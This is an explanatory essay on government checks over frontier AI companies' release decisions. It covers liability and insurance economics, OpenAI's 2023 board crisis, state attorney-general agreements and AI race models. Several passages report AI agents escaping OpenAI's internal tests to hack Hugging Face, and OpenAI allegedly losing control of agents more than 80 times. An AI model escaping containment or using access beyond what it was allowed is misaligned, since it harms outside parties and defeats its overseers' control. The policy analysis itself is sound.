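# Government safeguards against rash release decisions by AI companies

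## Why a company's release decision might need a public check

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. In most of the world, the company that builds a model also decides when to release it to people outside the company, whether to a few selected partners or to everyone. Governments have started to limit that decision. Some require companies to publish their safety plans, some require outside audits, and a few claim the power to hold a model back or pull it from the market. The case for these limits depends on a claim about what goes wrong when companies decide alone, and parts of that claim could be false even if the rest is true.

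### What a release decision consists of

At OpenAI, several groups take part in the release decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the safety plan the company adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the risks and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process. This committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

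Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), let the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, but they didn't need the consent of either. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the board and the Trust must now approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on "marginal risk", roughly the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of these reports.

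The people who decide whether to release a model rely on tests of whether it can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Staff compare the results with a threshold the company set earlier. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment, while a model with "Critical" capability could open new routes and needs safeguards while it is still in development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that other developers use thresholds differently, and that Meta's 2025 plan treats them more like tripwires that lead to "do not release" or "stop development". Many companies also leave no safety margin for anything the tests missed. In aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic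 accidents, but AI companies have mostly chosen for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

Testing can also delay a launch, which gives companies a reason to rush it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those earlier decisions may have settled the matter before anyone asks whether to release.

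A company usually deploys a model in stages. Its own staff use the model first, which is called internal deployment. Selected partners may get access next, and then the public, typically through a hosted service that runs on computers the company controls and can switch off. Some companies also publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately, and neither the company nor a government can recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a decision nobody can reverse can be controlled only before it is made.

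Outsiders know least about the internal stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites researchers who suggest that many companies may have no real governance for it. This matters because AI systems can cause harm before they are released. In mid-2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser) got out of OpenAI's internal tests and into another company's systems.

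### The argument in five steps

The argument for state safeguards goes like this:

1. Releasing a frontier model can seriously harm people who had no say in the release.
2. The company bears only part of that harm.
3. The company's internal checks are unstable, because the people they restrain can change or override them.
4. Market power weakens the outside checks, such as customers, investors and independent critics, that might otherwise hold the company back.
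5. Therefore the state should set a floor, a minimum of care that no company may go below.

The first four are empirical. Evidence could show any of them to be false, or true of one company and false of another.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for small harms but much harder to settle for large ones. Many AI experts think frontier systems could soon cause a major catastrophe. Trout takes this possibility seriously but concedes that there is little consensus about it. Much of the argument therefore depends on a forecast.

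Past events support premise 3. OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Companies have also changed their written rules. OpenAI once said it would release no model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, this time to tighten it after an unreleased model reached outside systems, and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026 and has an appendix on commitments related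 to competitors. Frequent revision is probably healthy in a field that changes this fast, but the companies revising the rules are the same ones that want to launch, which supports the premise.

As for premise 4, the leaders of several laboratories said in September 2026 that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, since a company that waits may lose ground to competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

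Besides these four premises, the conclusion needs a fifth, that a floor set by the state would do more good than harm. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still reject state safeguards because they doubt the fifth. Officials may know too little to set the floor sensibly, and companies may shape the rules or the regulator to serve themselves, which is known as regulatory capture.

### Why lawsuits may not be enough

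An externality is a cost that a decision places on people who took no part in it. Customers who dislike how a chatbot behaves can cancel their subscriptions, which gives the company some reason to be careful. But if a criminal uses the chatbot to break into the records of a hospital that was never a customer, the hospital has no subscription to cancel. Trout reviewed the economic literature and found that market pressure generally does more to prevent accidents to customers than to bystanders.

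The usual legal answer is to let victims sue. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much of the basic work on when this is enough. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that if an injurer always had to pay for the harm it caused, its private costs would match the costs to society, and it would choose the right amount of care on its own. The court would only have to measure the damage. Government officials wouldn't need to know how to make a model safe, which is an advantage because AI companies know far more about this than they do.

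*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier models, the first factor favours lawsuits, while the second and third favour regulation, at least where the potential harm is very large or hard to trace. For example, a company hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

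Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem in one line. A company facing liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society would rather minimise x + p(x) × h. The two match only if victims always sue and the company can always pay.

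A company worth $50 billion might plan a release that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it has, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. Its own expected loss is therefore only 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, even if the victims are certain to sue and win. If there is only an even chance of a suit, its expected loss drops to $0.25 billion.

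Suppose a safeguard costs $0.4 billion and would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $2.5 billion, so it is worth buying, but the company declines because its own expected losses would fall by only $0.25 billion. The company's incentive to prevent the accident is a tenth of what it should be. Its actual safety spending need not fall by the same factor, because that depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk.

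The result depends somewhat on the legal rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this gives a stronger incentive to take care. If a court would count the $0.4 billion safeguard as due care, the company buys it, because doing so frees it from the whole $0.5 billion expected loss. But the court has to know what due care is, which is hard for a technology whose makers disagree about which tests to run and what margin to leave.

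Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic were unclear cases. Those judgments used early 2025 valuations, which are now out of date, and a $500 billion harm would be far harder to pay for. Still, they show some tension within the argument. The richer a company is, the more it can lose in court, so premise 2 is weakest for some of the companies of most concern under premise 4. Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, and doubts that Altman would act much differently if OpenAI had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Trout thinks the race for market share is probably the stronger influence.

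Regulation also falls short in Shavell's model, because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the riskier ones. The best policy is often to combine regulation with liability. The state sets a standard lower than it would choose if it were relying on regulation alone, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies above it. This is a fairly precise version of the "floor" in step 5. The combination stops working when companies can escape most of what they would owe, because liability then adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

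Shavell notes in a 1986 paper that a company that meets a minimum standard still does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may engage in the risky activity too often. A testing rule for AI models could therefore make each release safer without giving anyone a reason to release fewer models.

### Could insurance close the gap?

One reply is that the state could leave the details to insurers. Suppose the $50 billion company had to insure against the full $500 billion in harm. A fair premium would be $5 billion, equal to the expected harm. Buying the $0.4 billion safeguard would cut the premium to $2.5 billion, so the company would buy it. The insurer would in effect act as a private regulator, with its own money at stake if it misjudged the risk.

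This would work only if the state made the insurance compulsory. Nine tenths of the premium would cover losses that the company would never have to pay itself, so it has little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily. The insurer must also be able to see how careful the company is. If it cannot, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company no longer has even its own $50 billion at risk. Shavell shows that a company with full compulsory cover takes no care at all if the insurer cannot observe its level of care.

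The size of the insurance market also limits how much victims could recover. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and that the entire surplus behind US property and casualty insurance is around $1.1 trillion. If our company added $20 billion of cover to its own $50 billion, victims could recover $70 billion, or 14% of the harm. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people worry about. Insurers would also have to price events with hardly any history. Insurance deals with accidents, so it offers much less protection against deliberate misuse.

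Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the idea could still work if the mandate were narrow. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few major companies for catastrophic accidents only, and no developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. For disasters too large for any commercial insurer, Trout has proposed that the government charge the premium. That is close to a tax on expected harm, which Shavell also discusses. A $50 billion company cannot pay for a $500 billion disaster, but it can pay $5 billion for a 1% chance of causing one. Somebody in government would then have to estimate that 1%. Insurance looks useful alongside a floor, but it would be a poor substitute for one in the worst cases.

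### The main kinds of safeguard

Governments have tried or proposed several ways to set minimum standards for release decisions. Of those below, only approval and recall are enough on their own to let an authority stop a release against the company's will.

- Disclosure is a duty to tell the public or an authority what a company tested, what it found, or what went wrong.
- A safety framework is a company's written plan that sets out which dangers it tests for, what results would call for safeguards, and who decides.
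- Pre-release testing is an examination of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, by the company, a contractor or a government body.
- A third-party audit is an outside body's check of whether a company does what its framework or the law requires.
- Approval regulation, also called licensing, forbids a company to release a model until a public authority permits it.
- Recall is a power to make a company restrict or withdraw a model already in use, and it works only while the company still controls the copies.

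## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and what it showed about self-government

Premise 3 of the argument, that a company's internal checks are unstable, relies heavily on one episode. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive. Five days later he was returning, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

### A charity in control of a company

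Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the computing bills, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors agreed to limit their returns to at most 100 times their investment.

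The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can replace them, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission. As a rule, only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue if a nonprofit's directors neglect that duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the Harvard Law Review published in 2025.

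Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no vote on the nonprofit's board. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) puts its commitment at upward of $13 billion, much of it in Microsoft cloud credit, and its reported share of the subsidiary at 49%.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in solidarity. Microsoft said it had known nothing about the plan.

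Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. It also assured OpenAI's other employees that it had jobs for them.

On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter in which they told the board to reinstate Altman and resign, and threatened to leave for Microsoft if it refused. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

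Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the board as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined.

### What the directors objected to

The board's only stated reason at the time was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, so outsiders offered their own explanations. Lostri and colleagues, writing eleven days after the dismissal, interpreted it as a dispute about speed. They pointed to a reported letter in which OpenAI researchers warned of a breakthrough called Q*, and to a paper by Toner that praised Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's. The board had also reportedly asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about taking over and merging the two companies.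 Their interpretation was an inference, and they conceded that the trigger was still unclear.

Better evidence came in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure reached trial and people directly involved in the crisis testified under oath. Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reported. The pattern included problems with "honesty and candor", according to Robertson and Lopatto's trial blog (2026). Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence before the vote, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

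Some of the complaints were about releases. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, spoke of "extreme concern" on the board over that release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Murati described a more direct breach, testifying that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

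Altman denied the central charge, testifying that "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the conflict to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, but the suit was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of 2023 is right. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision to remove him.

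The directors' documented complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them. The popular account, in which they fired a reckless chief executive to stop a dangerous model, goes well beyond the record. Their complaint still matters for release decisions, because directors who learn of a launch from social media cannot have weighed its risks beforehand.

### How staff and investors can undo a board

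Lostri and colleagues concluded from the reversal that AI companies have no credible way to commit themselves to moving slowly, and that any slowing down would have to come from government. OpenAI had about as strong an internal check as a company could write into its founding documents, and commercial pressure overrode it within a week. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where governments relied on voluntary frameworks for decades and software makers kept shipping insecure products. They left open whether regulating AI would be wise on balance.

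Toner and McCauley reached a similar view in The Economist in May 2024. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's design could be a model for others, but came to believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. Their testimony is useful because they had held the board's power themselves, though they also had an interest in blaming the structure for the failure of their decision to remove Sam Altman.

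*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how the threat of a takeover can lead a company to drop a safety practice that its shareholders value. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly safety practice. One small shareholder would gain $100 by selling. She cares about safety, and would give up $10,000 if that alone would keep the practice in place. But if there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her decision settles the outcome, holding out is worth $1 to her, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who expect such a bid drop the practice themselves, before a bidder can take advantage of it.

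OpenAI had blocked that route, since no bidder could buy control of the nonprofit. According to the chapter, the danger came from "superstakeholders", who own a share of future profits and also supply something the company cannot do without. OpenAI's staff supplied scarce skills and Microsoft supplied computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

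Both groups had a lot to lose. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. When a share sale went through in February 2024, it valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so shares worth $1 million at the old price were now worth about $2.8 million.

The chapter presents this account of motives as speculation, and at least one employee's testimony doesn't fit it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the staff letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her account appeared on Sarkari Forms, a site that reposts news. If other signers shared her reason, greed explains less of the revolt than the chapter suggests.

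But the board was in trouble whatever the signatories wanted. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, keeping Altman out would have meant running an empty company while the same people built the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. This changes premise 3 slightly, because Altman's staff and OpenAI's largest investor overruled the board, rather than Altman himself, and no clause in the charter gave them the power to do so.

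### Was it the structure or the directors?

Another reading is that the directors simply handled Altman's firing badly. They had prepared for months, but they published only a single vague sentence of explanation and gave their main partner no warning. Murati, whose complaints had helped build the case against Altman, pressed them for fuller reasons and wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times. If the board had set out its evidence on the first day, it might have kept enough staff support to survive.

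This is a serious objection to treating the crisis as proof that profit always wins. WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company, which fits poor judgment at least as well as irresistible pressure. But the objection is a weak defence of self-government. If the last check on a frontier company works only when a handful of part-time directors also run a flawless campaign for the loyalty of its staff, the public cannot count on it. The objection also applies to the state, because officials too can misjudge a company or explain themselves badly.

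One failure is also weak evidence about company structures in general. Foundations own many large companies in Europe. The Harvard chapter reviews research that found these companies fairly profitable and, on some accounts, better at keeping to a mission, particularly where the foundation's directors stay separate from the managers. Companies could also change how they pay people and raise money. The chapter considers share awards that depend on meeting safety goals, and low-interest debt that converts into equity, diluting the existing owners, if the company abandons its mission.

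Both ideas have practical problems. Someone has to measure safety, and that person controls everyone's pay. Share awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The debt needs lenders who will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and it is hard to find enough of them to lend what AI companies need.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

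The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic chose a different design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against investors' returns. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with the right to elect three of the five directors. Investors elect one of the other two, and founders and employees elect the last. The Trust's right was due to take full effect eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. The Harvard chapter calculated that the Trust would have its majority by 2025.

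Unlike OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, this one gives investors and staff their own directors, which may make the majority less likely to misjudge how those groups would react. Because the Trust works through elections, it can also change the board's direction gradually, without a confrontation over the chief executive.

But Anthropic has superstakeholders too. Its employees own shares, and Google and Amazon have invested enormous sums. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and as of early 2025 two of the original five had left and not been replaced. Some of the European research suggests that trustees need to feel like owners, and the chapter expresses doubt that people on such short terms will.

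Enforcement is probably the weakest part. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can sue the trustees. Those plaintiffs might well sue trustees who cost the company money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who approve an unsafe and profitable release. At a nonprofit, a state attorney general can bring that case, and this power turned out to be the most durable part of OpenAI's original design.

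### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to convert its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so both states' attorneys general could object. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI agreed under their pressure to leave the nonprofit in control.

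In October 2025 both officials agreed not to oppose the revised plan, on conditions. The fullest public statement of these is the agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta, California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for release decisions are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
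- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.
- OpenAI must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move out of California.

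Senior company officials must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute. Delaware secured similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The committee already had the power to halt a release, and the agreement made it harder for OpenAI to take that power away quietly. This power is also easier to use than the power to fire the chief executive, which the board used in 2023. Holding back one model leaves the company's leadership in place, and it seems less likely to make 700 employees threaten to leave for a rival.

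The agreement gives the officials much less. They learn in advance about changes to the company's governance, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to warn them of a release or to report what the committee blocked or allowed. When OpenAI cancelled a release in 2026, for example, the agreement did not require it to disclose the committee's role. Several of the protections also last only as long as the nonprofit keeps its special shares, and the nonprofit's board can give up those shares. All of this depended on OpenAI being a charity, so the two officials had no such power over Google, Meta or Anthropic.

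Critics of the restructuring disagreed about its merits. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

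The overlap between the two boards supports Weissman's view. At first Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required a second such director within a year, and in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That made two out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by campaigners against the deal. Christiano also joined the safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

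### From agreement to lawsuit

OpenAI was among the first to invoke the conditions. In April 2026 it told the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a letter that Musk's lawsuit threatened the structure they had agreed with it, and asked them to investigate him, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. A month later, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen the deal in light of the trial evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

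The harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were running on experimental models, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them, although the committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops its models. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware also served a subpoena, a year after it had cleared the restructuring.

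On 16 November 2026 California sued the nonprofit and the company. It sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than for breach of the 2025 agreement. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered Bonta's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, a year of promised quarterly meetings had not given the state the information it wanted most.

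OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, had published detailed reports on the incident, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could force changes that the 2025 agreement left to OpenAI's directors, but Bonta asked for it four months after the attack.

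## Market power and the pressure to release first

People who want the state to restrain AI companies often combine two claims. The first is that rivalry discourages testing, because a company that spends another month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. The second is that large companies are hard to restrain, because customers, suppliers and even governments come to depend on them. Premise 4, that market power weakens the outside checks on a company, contains some of both. But the two claims suggest different remedies. If rivalry is the main cause of rash releases, breaking up a large company could make releases more dangerous.

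### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures how much a team minds losing.

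Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(e × n). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls to zero.

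In this model, if the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds nearly the opposite. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by breaking a mutual slowdown. AI companies release many AI systems and watch one another closely, so this second model is probably closer to their situation, and it supports telling outsiders about internal capabilities.

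Fudenberg and Koh also find that whether profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention depends on how likely a disaster is to end their own profits. Both firms race when that danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Because the firms in the model care only about their own losses, the result offers some hope of avoiding disasters that would ruin the whole industry, but much less of avoiding accidents that mostly hurt people outside it.

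In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If all three adopted the common pace that maximises their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one slowed to that pace, the chance would fall only to 57%. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two laboratories racing and 81% with four.

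These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition for customers so that the laboratories would race that fast. This competition explains about 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario, averaging two ways of calculating it, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The rest arises because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it adds.

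*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In a two-player game with 338 participants, each player chose every round between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half steps and more money but with a growing chance of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the unsafe player bore all the risk, so the experiment is only weak evidence about companies whose accidents hurt outsiders.

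Competing to release first does not necessarily make products less safe. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first to market, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that they avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, the danger comes from competing without such pressures, and governments can provide at least regulation and liability.

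### A worked example, with and without a rival

Two companies, A and B, are about to release similar models. The first to release earns 100 and the second earns 40, and if they release together each earns 70. Each can rush, or it can do extra testing that delays the release and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. An accident costs the company that caused it 200, and it costs outsiders 2,000.

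If B tests, A expects 100 − 5% × 200 = 90 by rushing and coming first, or 70 − 1% × 200 = 68 by testing too. If B rushes, A expects 60 by rushing or 38 by testing.

| A's expected profit | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 68 | 38 |
| A rushes | 90 | 60 |

A and B each do better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush, and each expects 60 instead of the 68 it would expect under a rule that made both test. Outsiders would gain far more from the rule, which would cut their expected losses from the two releases from 200 to 40.

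If the companies promised each other to test, A would gain 22 by breaking its promise while B kept its own. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree, and Gan notes that even a common rule on the pace of research would raise competition-policy questions. A rule set and enforced by the state avoids much of this difficulty.

Liability could also change the result. Rushing brings a company 30 in extra sales whatever its rival does, while testing cuts the chance of an accident by four percentage points. A company would therefore choose to test if it expected an accident to cost it more than 750. That is about a third of the total harm, so courts wouldn't have to recover everything, but they would have to recover much more than the 200 the company loses now.

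Now remove B. A no longer loses sales to a rival, but delay still costs it something, such as the revenue from the weeks it waits. Testing saves A 8 in expected losses. It saves outsiders another 80, so together they save 88. A monopolist therefore tests if the delay costs it less than 8, and it releases too early whenever the delay costs between 8 and 88. (If customers also lose by waiting, the upper limit is lower.)

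A monopoly would release some models more carefully than two rivals would, but it would still ignore most of the harm. The race models partly obscure this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm loses everything in a disaster in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and Gan's joint-profit rule likewise leaves out losses to anyone but the laboratories. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, the case for a minimum standard set by government doesn't depend on showing that AI companies are racing or that they are monopolies.

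### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has produced some of the best evidence on whether delaying a release hurts a company in practice. The company circulated a draft prospectus in September 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October.

Anthropic said in its draft IPO filing that new models drive customers' usage, and with it revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and that the company warned its safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two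 customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

The 80% figure overstates what a delay would cost, because many customers move from an old Claude model to a new one. If the new one came three months late, some would leave for a competitor and others would keep using the old one. The cost of waiting depends almost entirely on the split between these groups, which the prospectus figures picked out by reporters don't show.

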